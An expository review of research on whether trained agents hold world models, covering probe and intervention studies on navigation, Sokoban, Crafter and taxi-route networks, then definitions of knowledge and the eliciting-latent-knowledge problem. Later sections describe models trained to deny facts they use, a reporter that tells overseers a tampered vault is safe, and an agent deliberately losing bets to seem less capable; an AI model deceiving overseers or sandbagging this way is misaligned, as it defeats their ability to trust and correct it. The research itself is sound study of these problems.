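These agents had to navigate many houses, with their coordinates measured from a new starting point each time. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in one house with fixed coordinates. It memorized the shortest paths and succeeded 100% of the time in that house but never in a new one. This fits the theorems on task variety, such as those of Cifuentes, which derive a model from competence at many tasks rather than success at one.

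Agents with a depth camera also navigate new houses well, but Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a floor plan in their memories. The researchers suggest that sight allows easier solutions. This is compatible with the theorems, since an agent has less reason to remember what it can see. The agents could still have a different kind of map from the one the researchers tried to read out.

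### Plans in Sokoban agents

Researchers later intervened directly on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network design from 2019 that plays the game well without a built-in simulator. Its memory has three layers, each a grid the same shape as the board with 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The researchers trained the network on 250 million moves in puzzles with different layouts.

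They guessed that such an agent might store two things about each square: the direction, if any, in which a box will next leave it, and the direction, if any, from which the player will next enter it. Linear probes given only the agent's 32 activations for one square predicted these directions far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

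Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a route runs into an obstacle, another replaces it. The decoded routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five moves before starting. The agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the stage of training when the probes began to work well.

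To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for two kinds of puzzle, 200 of each, in which the long route was either the player's path or a box's path.

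| Layer edited | Player's path, probe's patterns | Player's path, random patterns | Box's path, probe's patterns | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, and their success varied widely between patterns. The result for boxes is therefore weak in the first layer but strong in the third.

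An agent might produce good plans without representing what its actions do, so a plan is not quite a model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of a similar network. They could often read the plan without a probe. Of the 96 numbers the network stores for each square, 59 represent planned paths. For example, one of them might be high when a box on that square is going to move right.

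When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of these 59 path numbers at every step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 numbers lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path numbers lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the path numbers directly could also change the agent's next move. This worked 86% of the time for the numbers that represent box movements, compared with 83% for edits based on a probe. For the player's own movements, the rates were 53% and 21%.

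The network builds its plan using small sets of weights, which it applies in the same way at every square. One set copies the signal for "right" to the next square on the right. Others do the same for other directions, or work backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path and spread back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they trained separately. They describe these weights as part of a learned model of how actions change the board. Such a model goes beyond both the test of Li and colleagues and Conant and Ashby's mapping.

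The puzzles differed in layout but had the same rules and aim. Bush and colleagues show examples of their agent adapting its plans to extra boxes, or to walls that appear and disappear during play, but they do not give a success rate for these. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which stabilized the longer paths. The network's rule for extending a path therefore also worked on a larger board, but training had set the rule's strength for small boards.

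The design also makes planning easier to learn, because its memory has the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in an agent of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What a value estimate depends on

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a model in a different part of an agent, the *critic*. The critic is paired with the agent's policy during training and estimates how much reward is still to come. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers food and materials, makes tools and tries to mine a diamond. Every game has a new map.

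Naderi and colleagues edited game situations and compared the critic's value estimates. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, but a critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever a diamond was in view, with or without the pickaxe. They created four versions of each situation, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both got the highest estimate in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. In 99.3% of cases, the critic rated a ripe plant above an unripe one, which the player cannot usefully eat. In 82.3% of cases, nearby water raised the estimate most when the player was both thirsty and in poor health.

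These results show that the critic's estimates reflect several rules of the game. They are weaker evidence of an internal model, because Naderi and colleagues edited the input rather than the activations. The input already includes whether there is a diamond and a pickaxe, so a representation of either would not count as learned under Li and colleagues' definition. The critic learned how the two combine, but it could store this as an association between the combination and reward. The critic also only helps to train the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, so the policy need not use any model the critic contains.

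In 69% of 10,000 games, the agent died by walking into lava. It lost 0.1 points each time its health dropped, but none for dying in lava. Just before nearly all of these deaths, its food, water or energy had almost run out. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. An agent that planned with an accurate model of the original rewards would choose the lava, but an agent could also learn the habit by trial and error without one.

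Each new map changed the layout but kept the same rules, as in Sokoban. Naderi and colleagues did not test whether the agent could adapt to new rules, such as stone pickaxes being able to mine diamonds. Their results therefore fit the theorems on variety but are only a weak test of them.

### Taxi routes and detours

There is also evidence that networks can succeed without a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin and a destination, then a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and the network learned to predict the next turn. It was not trained as an agent, since it received no reward for arriving, but it could navigate a route by repeatedly choosing its top prediction.

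Vafa and colleagues trained each network on either shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

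Legal moves are a poor test of whether a network has a model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses pairs of routes that have led to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same sequences of turns are possible after both routes, and the test checks whether the network treats them that way. Networks trained on shortest routes, altered shortest routes and random walks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1.

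Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A true map with random errors at the same rate produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

The detour test sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A route to the destination always remained. The table gives the fraction of routes that were valid for different probabilities of a forced detour at each step.

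| Routes in training | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The network that was best at finding shortest routes failed about a third of the time when only one turn in a hundred went wrong. Its training routes rarely passed through the places where a bad turn leaves a driver, whereas random walks go everywhere. Results for the board game Othello were similar. A network trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

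This supports the prediction that success alone does not require a model. It supports the prediction about variety too, but less clearly, because the networks were also trained on different amounts of data. The training set of random walks was nearly 40 times as large as the set of shortest routes and almost three times as large as the set of altered shortest routes.

### A second look at the taxi network

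The random-walk network had a much better map than its routes implied. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. By comparing the activations at one layer with these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They then used the patterns to move the taxi within the network's representation. They picked two intersections, each one turn from the same destination, that needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn was the right one for the new position. The network never made that turn without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they added a random intersection's pattern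 instead.

Beckmann and colleagues also tried the same edit with the directions a linear probe had learned. These edits succeeded in at most 59% of trials, although the probe could read the position almost as well as the averaged patterns did. So the directions that are good for reading a fact out of a network are not always the ones the network uses.

The network also represents streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's pattern, fed the network a turn, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. That pattern belonged to the correct next intersection for 77% of the streets tested. Another part of the activations represents the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

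The bad routes come mainly from the network losing track of its position on this map. It stores patterns for about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap, and a strong signal for one partly activates others. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another one can become the strongest, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Most of these turns are also legal at the current intersection, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

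The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to reconstruct the map. Forced detours also lead to them. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position signal, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. They also examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations identified the right intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test of continuations.

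A network can contain an accurate map and still navigate as if the map were inaccurate. A taxi that loses its place is unreliable, but behaviour alone did not show where the defect lay. Behavioural tests can therefore miss a model that the network contains, and probes can find one that it doesn't use.

The networks trained on shortest routes are different. The table compares Beckmann and colleagues' findings for the three types of network. An edit counts as effective for an intersection if it changes the next turn correctly in more than half of the trials.

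| Routes in training | Intersections identified with 90% accuracy | Intersections where the edit is effective | Next intersection predicted correctly | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The figures in the first column are far below the 90% success of Vafa and colleagues' probe, perhaps because they weight every intersection equally and come from a different way of reading the activations. Even so, the networks trained on shortest routes have a working compass. With this and a partial map, they can find shortest routes on familiar kinds of journeys but cannot recover from detours, as one would expect if narrow success requires only part of a model. Beckmann and colleagues also consider training data the most important influence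 on whether a map develops, although their comparison has the same confound between the variety and the amount of data.

### Good predictions that do not transfer

A network that has a general model of its world should be able to use that model for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a small sample of the gravitational forces on the planets, which Newton's law determines from the planets' masses and distances, but it predicted other forces poorly. When they looked for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. A comparison program given the true masses,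 positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Every training sequence used a different solar system, but the task was always to predict the next position. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass, so a network that predicts orbits needs little information about that mass, even though the force depends on it. This weakens the result as evidence that the network misunderstands orbits. The result is consistent with the theorems, which require an agent to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test.

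Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, and the networks' top prediction for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. But when they trained the networks further on small sets of arbitrary labels for board positions, the networks often gave different labels to two games that had led to the same board. By this measure, a transformer trained on the 20 million games did no better than an untrained one.

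The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which is all that predicting legal moves requires. The taxi network also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, but it can still tell those intersections apart. So a network that tends to group states by what one can do in them may still have a more detailed model.

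### Language models and robots

These methods are harder to apply to language models, whose tasks are far more varied and whose worlds have no complete list of states. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles about how three people are seated. It answered every question correctly when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. It scored only 0.21 on the test of continuations, because it often judged the same further clue differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. The study is old by the standards of language models. The later findings about the taxi network also make the result ambiguous, since GPT-4 might have represented the arrangements correctly but failed to use them consistently.

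Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Lepori and others found that language models could form a representation of new information in their prompt but sometimes failed to use it when they needed it. An experimenter who used only a probe would have concluded that such a model had what it needed for the task.

The simulated houses leave out much of the difficulty that real robots face. Wijmans and colleagues' agents always received their exact position, and their movements had no random errors. They also began each journey with an empty memory, whereas a working robot may stay in one building for months. A robot whose wheels slip would have to correct its estimate of its position as well as remember the walls, and an accurate map would be of little use if the robot lost its place, as the taxi network did.

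## Whether a model used for control counts as knowledge

The taxi network contains an accurate map of Manhattan and still gets lost, so one could reasonably say either that it knows the city or that it doesn't. The choice matters to anyone trying to find out what a trained network knows. One way to settle such cases is to define knowledge by what it allows an agent to do.

### A definition based on action

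Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a way to recognize machines that might gain power over the future. He suspected that an agent needs knowledge of its environment to have power over it. He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly builds up knowledge of the people it lives with. He also imagined a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asked how to test whether knowledge is accumulating in one part of it.

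He first tried definitions that compare the part with its surroundings, and found a counterexample to each. Resemblance fails because a map in a computer's memory is a string of zeros and ones and looks nothing like a coast. Shared information is too broad, because light from the Earth leaves traces on a rock in orbit, giving the rock a great deal of information about human affairs. Counting only digital information doesn't help either, because a camera that records everything would then count as having more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but understands what happened.

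In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a follow-up post from June 2021, Flint turned to how knowledge affects what an agent does. He compared two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and carries on. Suppose someone could freeze the world as each kart enters a right-hand bend and swap the bend for a left-hand one. The camera kart has partly committed to turning right, so it takes the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally. The bumping kart does just as well either way. Flint proposed measuring an agent's knowledge by how much its performance suffers from such a switch.

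This definition works in the case where the earlier ones failed. If the bumping kart also saves readings from many sensors to a hard drive, it holds more information about the track than the camera kart does, but the switch still doesn't affect its driving.

The test can seem backwards, because people usually think of knowledge as making them more flexible. Flint answers with the example of someone who grows up without technology and then learns to use a search engine. This person copes better in most situations, but would do worse in a world where search engines gave false answers.

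Flint rejected his own definition of knowledge because of the example of a ship that maps a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. Under that definition, no knowledge accumulates on board, although a visitor could watch an accurate map being made. The problem is also practical, because if his vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology, he would want to know before it acted on the model.

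The replies suggest a way to fix this problem. Charlie Steiner wrote that we count the sunk map as knowledge because we expect maps to be readable by the agents around them. Another reader pointed out that someone could also retrieve the kart's hard drive, so if the map counts, the drive should too. This reader thought the two differ in how much calculation it takes to get from each to a decision about where to steer. John Wentworth treated a lack of knowledge as a constraint on action. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to forge them the same way, and a piece of paper recording which is which removes that constraint.

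Combining these replies gives a workable definition. An agent knows something if it has information about that thing that would let it steer toward its goals in varied circumstances without much further calculation, even if it has not used the information yet. By this definition knowledge comes in degrees and depends on the agent's goals, as Flint conceded to another reader. But he asked that reader whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe.

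### Laws and present states

An agent can know how its environment works without knowing the environment's current state. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The referee knows that the linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he repeats their mistake. His model of the situation is still perfectly accurate, and nobody in his position could have done better, but he doesn't know whether the player was offside.

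A second referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes someone has bribed them. He has all the evidence he needs about the player's position but still gets the call wrong, because he is mistaken about how the linesmen arrive at their reports.

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns only knowledge of laws, since its agents always see the current state and nothing about it is hidden. Flint's switch of bends tests knowledge of the state instead. It doesn't detect the camera kart's knowledge of how its tyres grip the road, because the grip is the same in both bends. Detecting that would require switching the track for one covered in ice.

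A record of states isn't a substitute for laws. Flint imagined carving the moon's position into a piece of wood each night. The carvings are simple and accurate, but they don't give their owner the power to act that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does.

### What an outsider can compute

Someone who plotted every point where the bumping kart hit a wall could draw the track. The kart itself has no such drawing, and changing the track ahead would not change how it steers. An agent therefore need not hold the information that an outsider can compute from its behaviour.

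A world model extracted from a capable agent's choices reflects information that the agent holds, though perhaps only as a lookup table. If a lever opens a door three times in ten, an agent that stores the number 0.3 can work out that the chance of more than five openings in twenty pulls is about 58%, and bet accordingly. An agent that stores only a table of the right bets for up to ten pulls has no entry for twenty. Both agents meet the definition of knowledge for up to ten pulls, but only the agent with the number meets it for longer series.

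### What an agent can report

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* shows that information can guide a network's behaviour without appearing in its answers.

In a 2025 paper, researchers trained three families of language models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. A second language model then tried to guess the secret using several techniques. The most effective was to write the beginning of a reply and let the trained model complete it, which often revealed the fact. Techniques that inspected the model's activations also helped, though less.

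The researchers had taught these models to deny what they knew, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a gap arises on its own. It does show that neither competent action nor a sincere-sounding answer is enough to establish what a network knows.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the gap between using information and reporting it. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, predicts the video a camera will record, given the video so far and a proposed series of actions. A search program goes through many such series and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

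One series of actions might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video for those actions looks perfect, so the search may well choose them. But the predictor presumably has information about the picture, because it could hardly have predicted what the camera would show without it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a network to report the information it has about facts its questioners can't observe.

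The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in words, and to train it on cases that people can check. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

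The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the person is right. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

Penalizing complexity favours the simulator over the direct translator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept. But the translation gets harder as the predictor grows, and simulating a person doesn't.

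Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this worry. Suppose that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent simulates it. The first result rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely honesty is. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the network as well as at its answers.

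Later proposals try to get around the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains language models under evaluators of differing quality, in the hope that they will behave as an ideal evaluator would want. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for a way to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.

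### What a proof would contribute

A proof that competent agents contain models would give this project some assurance that there is something to elicit. Christiano and colleagues argue informally that the predictor must have information about the tampering. Friedl and colleagues go further, using the 2024 theorem on robust agents to conclude that an agent's honest answer to a question will be correct if the agent is close enough to optimal under every change to its environment and its observations determine the answer. Otherwise, an honest agent could be wrong, like the referee who suspected bribery.

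The proof works from choices, so it would not show which activations hold the information about the camera, or whether any small group of them does. Anyone building a direct translator would still have to find this out by experiment, with probes and edits like those researchers have used on the taxi network.

It also wouldn't supply a translation between the agent's concepts and ours. In the extraction procedure, the outsider provides a list of states and describes every goal in terms of that list, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues the goals as described. Friedl and colleagues likewise assume that agent and questioner use the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat translation as the hard part. A person might think of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor might record what lies at each point in space. That translation is easy, but they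 worry about networks whose concepts match nothing in human thought. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that some mapping between the two models exists but leaves how to find it as an open problem.

A shared language could also fail without anyone noticing. If a person gives an agent the goal "keep the diamond in the vault", an agent that takes this to mean "keep a diamond on the screen" will do equally well in every case the person can check. Bets don't avoid this problem, and Flint adds that a deceptive agent might deliberately lose bets to seem less capable. The theorems exclude such an agent by assuming the agent does nearly as well as possible at every goal.

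Finally, the proof would not cover facts that make no difference to the agent's tasks. Suppose the thief's picture stays in place forever, and after putting it up the thief either takes the diamond or leaves it. If the video is the same in both cases, the predictor can predict just as well without information about which happened, and even a perfect reporter couldn't say. The predictor does need information about the picture, though, and a person who learned of the picture would reject the plan. This fits the informal criteria for knowledge that Christiano and colleagues use, which require that the fact matter to the network's training loss and that some feature of the network's computation track the fact and thereby lower the loss.

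### Do the theorems support ascribing knowledge?

The case for counting such a model as knowledge begins with how we treat animals. We say that a fox knows where the henhouse is, without examining its brain, because it gets there from different directions and finds another way when a gate is shut. Philosophers who hold *dispositionalist* theories define belief by such patterns of behaviour. An agent that meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem passes a far stricter test than the fox. It succeeds at a huge range of goals, and its choices would differ if the facts were different, so an observer has much less freedom in interpreting it than in interpreting the doorstop. On this view, we shouldn't withhold the word "knowledge" because the agent stores its information in an odd format, just as we don't require a map to look like the coast.

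Those who deny that such a model counts as knowledge can point to *representationalist* theories, on which a belief is an inner state that stands for something. *General agents contain world models* claims that learning a good enough policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a model, meaning that one can be computed from the other. But a pupil who has learned Euclid's axioms doesn't yet know all the theorems that follow from them. The agent may also be like a student who gets full marks on an exam by memorizing the answer to every question. We would hesitate to say that this student knows the subject.

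The exam comparison is a strong objection when an agent has a narrow range of tasks, but it applies much less to the agents in the theorem. We doubt that the student knows the subject because we expect a new question to cause trouble, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at every goal up to a certain depth. A student who could answer every possible exam question would know the subject by any practical standard. So if an agent meets the theorem's conditions, it seems right to say that it knows the laws of its environment, at least as far as its goals depend on them.

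Real agents may not meet the conditions, so the evidence has to come from the range of situations they handle well and from what experimenters find inside them. The guard of a real SmartVault would need more than knowledge in this sense, because a predictor could know exactly how cameras and thieves behave, act reliably on that knowledge, and still answer that the diamond is safe even when it is not.
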